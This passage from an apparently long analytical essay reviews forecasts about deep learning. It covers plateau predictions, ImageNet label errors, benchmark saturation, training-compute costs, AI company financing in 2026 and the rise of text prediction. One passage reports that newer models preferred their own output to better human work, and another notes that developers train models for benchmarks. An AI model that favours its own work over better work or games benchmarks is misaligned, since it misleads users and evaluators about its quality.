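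The panel that KDnuggets published in December 2018 included milder remarks. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at NVIDIA, wrote that the "low hanging fruits of deep learning have been mostly plucked". Andriy Burkov of the research company Gartner thought that personal assistants and chatbots were better than ever but had "reached their limits quite quickly". Zachary Lipton claimed, half-seriously, that 2018 had brought no developments, because the year's best results came from tuning and enlarging older methods. He added, as a "positive spin", that existing methods might produce better results with better hardware and software.

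Only Piekniewski clearly predicted a stall, though Marcus warned of one. Chollet limited his claim to problems that deep learning had already transformed. Anandkumar was explaining why researchers were moving on to harder problems, and Burkov was describing the products of the day. None of the six gave a figure or a deadline, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

### How the choice of scale can create a plateau

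Scores can also seem to level off because of how people plot them. In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin charted AI's progress in games, images, speech and language, and concluded that image recognition was slowing down because accuracy on ImageNet had jumped in 2012 and then risen by less and less. She later added a correction explaining that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit, however quickly they improve.

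She proposed using the negative logarithm of the error rate instead. With logarithms to base 2, the measure is easy to read, because it rises by one each time the error rate halves:

progress = −log₂(error rate)

Two improvements that look very different in accuracy can be equal on this scale:

| Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | −log₂(error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 10% to 5% | 3.32 to 4.32 |
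| 98% to 99% | 1 | 2% to 1% | 5.64 to 6.64 |

Both improvements halve the number of mistakes. If a company employs people to correct the mistakes, either one halves their work.

The same calculation works for real ImageNet results. The table below uses accuracies for well-known models, compiled in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). A model's single best guess counts as correct if it matches the official label.

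| Model | Year | Accuracy | Error rate | −log₂(error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 1.20 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 1.81 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 78.2% | 21.8% | 2.20 |
| NASNet-A Large | 2017 | 82.6% | 17.4% | 2.52 |
| ResNeXt-101, with extra data | 2018 | 85.4% | 14.6% | 2.78 |
| Noisy Student, with extra data | 2019 | 88.4% | 11.6% | 3.11 |

Measured in accuracy, the models gained about 7.3 points a year from 2012 to 2015 and 2.5 points a year from 2015 to 2019, a fall of two-thirds. On the logarithmic scale, the yearly gain fell by only about one-third. The slowdown Chollet described was real, but much of the apparent levelling off came from measuring progress in accuracy points.

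The last two models in the table are also evidence against Piekniewski's claim about data. Their developers found many more images outside the ImageNet training set, without using simulated games. The 2018 model was first trained on Instagram photographs, with hashtags as rough labels.

In February 2017, Constantin plotted six image benchmarks on the logarithmic scale and found steady progress on all of them, with the possible exception of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best error rate on MNIST was 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998 and 0.4% five years later. It took roughly 15 more years to fall to 0.21%, or 21 mistakes in the 10,000 test images. The second halving took about three times as long as the first, so progress slowed even on the logarithmic scale.

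Constantin concluded that "Just do exactly what you're doing, but more so" should keep improving narrow AI systems, at least for a while. This was a better forecast for image recognition than those that followed in 2018. She was less successful with language. In January, less than two years before BERT, she had found no clear sign that deep learning was beating the existing trend in language.

### ImageNet after the competition

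A system first beat the human score on ImageNet in 2015, although the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) points out that this score came from a single person. ImageNet's organisers ended the annual competition in 2017, but researchers kept using the dataset. They had tuned thousands of models on the same 50,000 test images, so later gains might have shown only that the models were getting better at those images.

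Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. On an easier measure that allows five guesses per image, its drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

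The ranking of the models hardly changed, though. The relation between the two scores was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test therefore brought slightly more than a point on the new one. If models had only adapted to the old images, the newest models should have gained the least on new images. Recht and colleagues found "no diminishing returns" and attributed the lower scores on the new test to slightly harder images. The result supports the view that ImageNet progress up to 2018 was genuine, but it also shows how much scores depend on small choices in collecting the images.

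A year later, Beyer and colleagues found a problem that this experiment could not have detected. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if the picture shows several objects. They kept the old images but replaced the labels, using models to suggest other possible labels and asking five people to judge each suggestion. About 29% of the relabelled pictures contained several objects or belonged to a category with more than one name, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

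The official labels agreed with the new ones only 90.0% of the time. Two models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 90.5%, so they predicted people's judgements slightly better than the official labels did. Gains on the official labels had also become less meaningful. An extra point on them went with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

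Some of the difference came from models learning which object ImageNet's labelling procedure tended to pick. Pictures in the category "desktop computer", for example, usually also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the objects in view would match the official label about 30% of the time, but the best models matched it 71% of the time.

This also helps reconcile the two studies. Recht and colleagues had copied ImageNet's labelling procedure, so a model that had learned the procedure's quirks would have kept that advantage on the new images. The models had become better at recognising objects, and the strongest had also become better at guessing ImageNet's labels.

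The most thorough count of the errors, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), used trained annotators to check all 50,000 test images. They found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed none of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images needed more than one label.

The best model they tested, EVA-02, scored 91% on both the old and the corrected labels. It scored 97% on single-object images whose original label was correct, but only 36% on those whose original label was wrong. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 46% on the wrongly labeled images, even though it was almost 14 points behind overall. At this level, a higher ImageNet score is no longer good evidence of better vision.

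Chollet's remark was correct for ImageNet, but scores leveled off later than he suggested. The best models of 2017 still had room to improve, because their error rate of about 17% was higher than bad labels could explain.

### Harder tests

The forecasts of a plateau looked worst in language. The SQuAD benchmark tests systems on questions about Wikipedia passages and scores answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. AI Index reports that the best score rose from 67 in August 2016 to 95 in May 2019. On a harder version, which added questions that the passage does not answer, the top score rose from 62 to 90 in the 13 months to June 2019. The KDnuggets panel took place during those 13 months.

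GLUE, a set of nine language tasks released in May 2018, lasted about as long before a system passed the score of non-expert humans. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in May 2019, and within five months a Google model was about one point below the human score. Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University had developed both, said that researchers were solving hard tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up", but that nobody had yet solved language understanding "in any satisfying way".

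Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this is. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 language benchmarks and calculated

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ noise)²)

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and the noise is its standard error, which describes how much the gap could vary by chance. If the scores are equal, the index is 1. If the gap is as large as the noise, the index is 0.37, and at twice the noise it is 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues treated 0.7 and above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that standard.

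Saturation was only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Larger tests and tests written by experts were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

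Akhtar and colleagues also explain why a flat graph is ambiguous. If the leading models cluster near the highest score a test allows, the test is saturated. If they cluster well below it, the researchers call the test stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The best ImageNet models of 2017 fit this second description better, since they clustered around 83% and later models reached 88%. Scores can also cluster because the test is faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, some automatic checks reject working code.

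Scores on many later tests have also approached the maximum. FrontierMath contains very difficult mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is the third edition of Chollet's own test of how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space. OpenAI described both scores as almost the maximum in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

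### Humanity's Last Exam

A recent example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. They intended it to be the last academic exam of its kind, with questions that have clear answers that nobody can quickly look up.

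The best model in the original paper scored 8%, partly because of how the benchmark's makers chose the questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) explains that the makers checked the questions against leading models before human experts reviewed them. Selecting questions that current models get wrong produces a very low starting score, so some of the early improvement was to be expected.

But the scores kept rising well beyond that. Grok-4, a 2025 model, scored about 25%, according to *ReThinker* (2026). *Watson & Holmes* reports that the top score on the public leaderboard had reached about 38% by February 2026. That spring, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and other tools, according to hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools, compared with 57.2% for GPT-6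 Astra.

The rise from 8% to 74.2% overstates the change a little, because the first models worked without tools. Without tools, scores rose from 8% to 56.8% by spring 2026. The error rate therefore fell by slightly more than half, from 92% to 43.2%, in little over a year. After AlexNet, the error rate on ImageNet took three years to halve.

Another difficulty is that a model with web search might find the answers online, since the questions are public. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript for signs of copying, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. These checks cannot rule out that a model saw answers during training, but they make it unlikely that looking up answers explains most of the increase in scores with tools.

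The exam is not yet saturated. Anthropic and hugobowne give five scores for recent models, ranging from 57.2% to 74.2%. These produce a saturation index of about 0.04, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low. However, the exam was meant to be the last of its kind, and it had lost most of its difficulty in under two years.

### Where the forecasts of a stall went wrong

Piekniewski had asked whether a network a thousand times bigger than AlexNet would be qualitatively better. Two years later, OpenAI built GPT-3, which had almost 3,000 times as many weights as AlexNet, and its writing was clearly better than GPT-2's. Piekniewski was thinking of images labeled by humans, and ten times more of those were hard to find. Language models can train on any text because they don't need such labels. His reasoning was sound for the kind of learning he knew best, but he applied it to all of deep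 learning.

Marcus made a similar mistake about everyday reasoning. He saw that supervised learning on neatly packaged data would not teach a system whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and concluded that AI would need other kinds of tools. Language models now answer such questions easily, and they learned to do so mainly from large amounts of ordinary text. They don't need to run programs or search the web to answer them, though Marcus could fairly point out that today's systems also do both.

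Burkov was right that the chatbots of 2018 had disappointed people, but wrong to call this their limit, since ChatGPT appeared four years later. In the same KDnuggets panel, Rachel Thomas, the founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, gave evidence that chatbots might soon improve. She expected rapid advances in language because researchers had just learned to reuse pretrained models for text, as they already did for images.

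Lipton's "positive spin" was the most accurate of the six people's remarks. He allowed that the older ideas the year's research relied on might have further to go, though some of his colleagues might have taken that reliance as a sign of exhaustion. He presented this optimistic reading as one of two possibilities, so calling it a forecast would be generous.

This verdict relies on benchmark scores, which the pessimists distrusted. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss, because an open problem has no answer key for a model to memorise and no faulty labels for it to reproduce.

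### Benchmark scores and useful work

The pessimists had a stronger case when they argued that high scores do not guarantee useful systems. Lipton predicted a "reckoning" for applied machine learning, in which more projects would fail because models find patterns in data without distinguishing the ones that will last. His deadline was vague, but the gap between performance on tests and in practical work remained eight years later.

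Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this gap by giving models its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) chose tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The top-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had come close to full marks on FrontierMath.

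Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate economic usefulness. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either to a human worker. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. In research they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

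The comparison between the two leading models is especially good evidence for the pessimists. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A single overall score can also obscure differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on the index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

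Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, and a model that fails its standard may still be very useful elsewhere. The gap is also not fixed. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, the best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, Anthropic reports a rise from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored far higher on Humanity's Last Exam, at 74.2%, but its gain there was much smaller, at 8.6 points.

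## Predictions that rising costs would stop models from growing

People who agreed that bigger models would work better could still doubt that anyone would keep paying for them. In the late 2010s, the computing power used to train the largest AI systems was growing far faster than computers were getting cheaper, so each new largest system cost more than the last. Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, said in 2019 that this growth would soon become unaffordable. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and researchers at Baidu gave reasons to expect that more computing power would keep improving results.

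### What OpenAI measured in 2018

Both sides could look at the same chart, from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It estimated how much computing power developers had used to train well-known systems. The unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a whole day. AlexNet's developers had trained it on two graphics chips for five or six days, so the estimate was

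2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s per chip × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

The factor of 0.33 is included because chips rarely run at full speed. OpenAI aimed for estimates that were correct within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly matters here, since AlphaGo Zero had used about 300,000 times as much computation in training as AlexNet. Training compute had grown roughly tenfold a year since 2012, after doubling about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

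Most of the growth in training compute came from researchers paying to use more chips at once, although chips had also improved. Until 2014 most training runs used one to eight graphics chips, and by 2016 large ones used 10 to 100. A better chip can do more work for the same money, but using more chips raised costs, since a hundred chips cost about a hundred times as much as one.

OpenAI thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. It estimated that the largest training runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Its co-founder Greg Brockman went further and told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years.

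The same data could support a gloomier view. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* pointed out that if people had underestimated how fast computing power was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress each unit of it produced, and probably also how long the growth could last.

### How long could anyone pay?

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated when the largest experiments would become too expensive to keep growing. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The computing power used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, but its price was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

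Carey took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one experiment, because Amazon and Google each spent about that much a year on research and development. Getting there from $10 million takes a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 multiplications by ten. At 1.1 to 1.4 years per multiplication, companies could keep up the trend for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, until 2022 or early 2023. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, as on the Manhattan Project, could keep it up for five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might end sooner. By his model, private companies would fall behind the trend before the end of Brockman's five years.

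Pesenti thought the limit was much closer. At a conference in July 2019 he said that there was a most that companies like Facebook and Google could afford to spend on an experiment, and that "we are reaching that already", according to VentureBeat (2019). He expected their use of computing power to keep growing, but by less than tenfold a year. He wanted more effort to go into efficient software and hardware. Facebook had just helped build Pluribus, a poker program that took only about $150 of cloud computing to train.

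He put figures on the limit that December, in an interview with *Wired* quoted in Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*. He said the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might now be in the millions of dollars. He ruled out costs in the hundreds of millions or billions, saying "it's not possible, nobody can afford that."

That statement contains two predictions, that tenfold yearly growth would end and that nobody would spend $100 million or more on an experiment. The second was much riskier than the first, which was almost bound to come true because tenfold yearly growth from $1 million in 2019 would have reached $10 trillion by 2026.

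### The price of a better ImageNet score

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected results from 1,058 papers to try to calculate what the extra money would buy, which neither Carey nor Pesenti had done.

The theoretical argument concerns large networks in which the number of weights has to grow with the number of training examples. Training computation is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least with the square of the number of examples. According to statistical theory, error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples, and at least 4² = 16 times the computing power.

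The published results were much worse. On ImageNet, computation rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 2⁹ = 512 times as much computation. A rougher measure, based on the number of processors and how long they ran, gave about the 14th power.

The best ImageNet error rate was then 11.5%. Reaching 5% would mean dividing it by 2.3, which would multiply the computing power needed by 2.3¹⁴, or about 116,000. Thompson and colleagues estimated that it would take about 100,000 times the computing power and cost around $100 billion. They estimated that reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰, or a hundred million trillion dollars. With a different curve that fitted the data about equally well, even the 5% target would cost $10¹⁹.

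They did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They argued that deep learning's progress would stagnate unless it became much more efficient. The paper's forecast was therefore conditional, and more careful than its enormous prices suggest.

### Scaling laws

The best evidence for continuing to enlarge models came from Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on successively larger portions of the same data, usually doubling the amount each time, and searched for the network size that worked best for each portion. The experiments covered translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of GPU time.

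In all four areas the errors followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power. With n for the amount of training data, it is

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here a sets the overall level of the error and b sets how quickly it falls. The constant c is the error that would remain however much data the model had, for example because some of the test labels are wrong.

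Suppose that b is 0.1 and c is small enough to ignore. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 21%, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. If c is too large to ignore, the gain is smaller. For example, if the error rate is 20% and c accounts for 5 points of it, ten times as much data shrinks only the other 15 points, and the total falls to 16.9%.

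The table uses the values of b that Hestness and colleagues measured and ignores c. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Task | b | Cut in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
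| Image recognition | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |

For the two text prediction tasks, "error" means a score that falls as the model gives the correct word or character a higher probability.

Better network designs reduced error but did not make it fall faster as training data grew. Hestness and colleagues therefore saw adding data and computing power as a safer way to improve models than searching for new designs, which depended on "unreliable epiphany". They still expected scaling to be expensive. They wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve much, and limits on computing power had already constrained their own largest experiments.

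The curves can also be used to check the estimated cost of an ImageNet improvement. Hestness and colleagues found that the best size of an image network grew with n^0.573, where n is the amount of training data. The computation needed for training is the size multiplied by the data, so it grew with n^1.573. Dividing 1.573 by the b of 0.309 gives about 5, so computing power should rise with roughly the fifth power of performance. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would then take about 70 times the computing power, compared with the 100,000 times that Thompson and colleagues estimated. Neither figure is reliable so far outside the data, but the gap between them shows that an estimate like $100 billion is very uncertain.

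Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that "the biggest lesson" of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that use computation win in the end, and by a large margin. He gave the falling price of computation as the main reason. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount of computation, so they build in human knowledge to get a quick improvement. A little later, far more computing power becomes available, and the general methods overtake theirs.

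### Tenfold growth stopped almost at once

The trend that OpenAI had reported ended soon after its publication. According to a 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computing power behind the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's.

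Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. The rate is lower when measured from AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally large for 2017. It used 1,860 petaflop/s-days by Carey's count, or about 1.6 × 10²³ calculations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 3,100 times as many in eight years, or a little less than threefold growth a year. Tenfold growth a year would have produced a 100-million-fold increase. Developers may have trained larger models since without publishing the figures, but no plausible unpublished run would be large enough to match that increase.

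Pesenti was therefore right that growth would continue more slowly, and Brockman was wrong. OpenAI's chart suggested faster growth over the next few years than occurred, as AI Impacts had suspected. Carey was right that the trend would last at most ten years but wrong about what would end it, because companies stopped following it long before they ran out of money. GPT-3 probably cost between $5 million and $12 million, according to the 2021 post, about the same as Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. A run large enough to stay on the trend would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, far below his ceiling of $20 billion.

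### Nine-figure runs did happen

Pesenti's limit on spending also held for a few years. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. That is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, so GPT-4 cost tens of millions of dollars. Some time in the next three years, developers passed the $100 million that Pesenti had thought impossible.

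He also ruled out a ten-figure cost, and on this measure no known run has reached $1 billion. However, the estimates include only energy and the part of the chips' working life that a run uses up. They leave out failed experiments and staff. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists staff and chips as the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4. An accompanying article, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, projected that the largest models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

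Pesenti was also wrong about ten figures, at least in the sense that a company can now afford a $1 billion run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this spending pays for answering customers' requests, but a $1 billion run would cost only about a tenth of the quarter's total.

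Costs never rose at the rate he described, either. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most demanding training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (likely range 2.0 to 2.9). A tenfold rise since GPT-4 averages about twofold a year. Epoch AI gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year. The estimates cover different years and models, but even the highest is far below tenfold a year.

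Epoch AI's figures show that higher spending contributed much more to the growth in training compute than cheaper chips did. Spending has grown 3.5-fold a year, while chips' performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of about 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. Sutton was right that methods able to use more computation would win, as GPT-3 and its successors illustrate. But he expected computation to increase because it was getting cheaper, whereas it increased mostly because companies were willing to spend more.

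The ImageNet projection is harder to score. The 5% target remains unmet, but the wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues counted are a bigger obstacle than money. They make the constant c in the scaling law too large for the error to reach the target. Thompson and colleagues fitted a curve without this constant, which implies that enough computing power can bring the error down to any level.

They also allowed too little for better algorithms. Their own data suggested that three years of algorithmic improvement was worth a tenfold increase in computing power, but they were unsure whether this applied to the best systems and left it out of their price estimates. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, halved every 17 months. In translation, the transformer outperformed a system from three years earlier while using 61 times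 less training compute. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. He measured this on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, so his rate does not apply to ImageNet training.

Thompson and colleagues had presented a choice between greater efficiency and stagnation. Developers became more efficient and spent far more money too.

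### What a useful model was worth

Carey and Pesenti both treated a large training run as research, and asked how much a company could afford to spend on research. Carey set the limit at the research and development budget of Amazon or Google. Pesenti spoke of what companies could afford "for an experiment". Neither asked how much customers might pay for the resulting model. If a model brings in more money than it costs, a company can spend more than its existing research budget on training it, because investors will lend against the expected income.

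OpenAI came closest to making this point in 2018. It noted that companies used most of their computing power to run finished networks rather than train new ones, so they could justify buying many more chips. It wrote that the growth might continue for several years given "sufficient economic incentive".

The incentive turned out to be very large. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, three times the rate of a year earlier. Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion a year by the end of July, after starting 2025 at $1 billion. At that rate Anthropic takes in about $180 million a day, so a run costing $500 million would equal less than three days of revenue. Revenue is not profit, and a new model also requires many other experiments, salaries and a great deal of hardware to serve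 its users, but aTraining cost that seemed absurd for an experiment in 2019 is now a modest part of the cost of a product.

Pesenti does not deserve much blame for missing this. ChatGPT did not appear until three years after his interview, and nobody could have looked up the revenue of a general-purpose chatbot in 2019. But he could have limited his claim to what Facebook would pay for research. Instead he said "nobody can afford that," which covered every future use of a large model.

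The optimists had not shown that scale would be profitable either. A scaling law can predict that ten times the data will improve a word prediction score by 14%, but not whether the better model will be able to write a usable computer program, or what a customer would pay for one. Hestness and colleagues correctly assumed, like many people at the time, that better accuracy would lead to better products, but their experiments did not test this.

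### Financing in 2026

Money may still limit the growth of models, since the companies that build them are spending more than they earn. In November 2026 Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). Its quarterly revenue had risen twelvefold in a year to $17 billion, but the company lost $23.3 billion in the same quarter. Computing and infrastructure cost less than $10 billion, so they cannot explain most of that loss.

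According to the filing, Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave, while its contracts for computing power generally run for years. This mismatch is more worrying than one quarter's loss. Anthropic warned that it might enter into such contracts "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized".

There are signs that this could happen. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) reported that the company's revenue rose by 141% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third, and estimated that it barely grew between July and September. He also pointed to companies such as CoreWeave, which rent out computing power and have borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand will keep rising quickly. Interest rates have gone up since. If demand disappoints, these companies and their lenders could be in trouble before the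 AI laboratories are.

Anthropic's computing costs have also grown faster than its revenue recently. They took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). In dollars, the costs rose by more than three-quarters in three months. But the third-quarter total included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year contracts for similar computing power, so part of the increase may be temporary.

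*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. This is compatible with Blodget's evidence, because a company can raise enough money for next year's chips and still be unable to repay it later. One quarter of slower growth is too little to establish a trend, especially for a company whose revenue had more than doubled the quarter before.

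The supply of chips may limit growth even if lenders stay willing to fund it. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of training compute. The leading laboratories have grown faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it. They cannot do that forever, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total production within a few years. Speeding up production would be expensive, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. That is as much as the world's entire hardware budget in 2018, when OpenAI wrote that "absolute limits remain far away".

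If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years, compared with less than a year and a half at the recent pace.

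## Predictions about which learning method would come next

More computing power improves a model only if its learning method can use that power. In 2015 most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled, and labelling was slow and expensive. That December, RE•WORK's panel gave predictions for the five years to the end of 2020. Six of the twelve replies included unsupervised learning, which needs no labels.

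### Why so many people expected unsupervised learning

Eli David of the cybersecurity company Deep Instinct gave the fullest reasons. He wrote that most of the world's data has no labels, and he thought the human neocortex learns mainly without them. Jörg Bornschein of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research considered supervised learning too limited for tasks such as controlling a robot. In their *Nature* review seven months earlier, LeCun and colleagues had also expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term", because people and animals learn mostly by watching the world, without being told what each object is called.

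Another argument, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2021, concerns how much information labels carry. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that is about 10 bits per picture, so the labels on a million pictures carry at most 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte. The pictures contain far more, and training a system only on labels does little to make it use most of that information.

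The six replies predicted a comeback for unsupervised learning, against the recent trend. It had helped to revive neural networks in the 2000s, when researchers trained one layer to reconstruct its input, trained a second to reconstruct the output of the first, and used labels only at the end to adjust the whole network. They later found that networks of simpler units, which turn negative sums into zero, learned well from labels alone, so the older procedure was mostly no longer needed.

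None of the six replies named a method. Many researchers had high hopes for generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. OpenAI's June 2016 post *Generative models* presented them as a way to make computers understand a world of three-dimensional spaces and moving objects. That December, Goodfellow's *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2016) listed learning from few labels and simulating possible futures among the uses of generative models, and gave the example of predicting the next frame of a video. A program that predicts text is a generative model too, but most of the excitement was about images.

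### How predicting text did the job

The comeback came mainly from transformers that learned to predict text. Take the sentence "She dropped the ice cube into her hot tea, where it slowly melted." The training program gives the model everything up to "slowly", and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Its error is

error = −log₂(probability of the correct word)

If the model gave "melted" a probability of 1/4, the error is 2 bits, whereas a probability of 1/2 would give an error of 1 bit. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make "melted" a little more probable in that position. Almost every word in a text can serve as a correct answer, so a 1,000-word article supplies about 1,000 training examples that nobody had to label.

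A model can reduce its error somewhat by learning grammar, such as that a verb is likely after "slowly". To reduce it further, the model has to learn facts, such as that hot tea melts ice. A model that predicts the text of film reviews does better if it tracks whether the reviewer liked the film, because "dreadful" is more likely after complaints than after praise. This is why training on prediction alone produces internal representations that are useful for other tasks.

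Predicting text well often depends on words that are far apart, and the recurrent networks of 2015 were poor at learning connections between them. LeCun and colleagues explained that the gradient in such a network shrinks or grows at every step back through the text. If it shrinks by 10% per word, only about 0.003% (0.9¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 words, so the network learns almost nothing from a connection of that length.

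A transformer connects distant words directly. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key, number by number, and adding up the results gives a match score. The model converts the scores into weights:

weight of word j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the words

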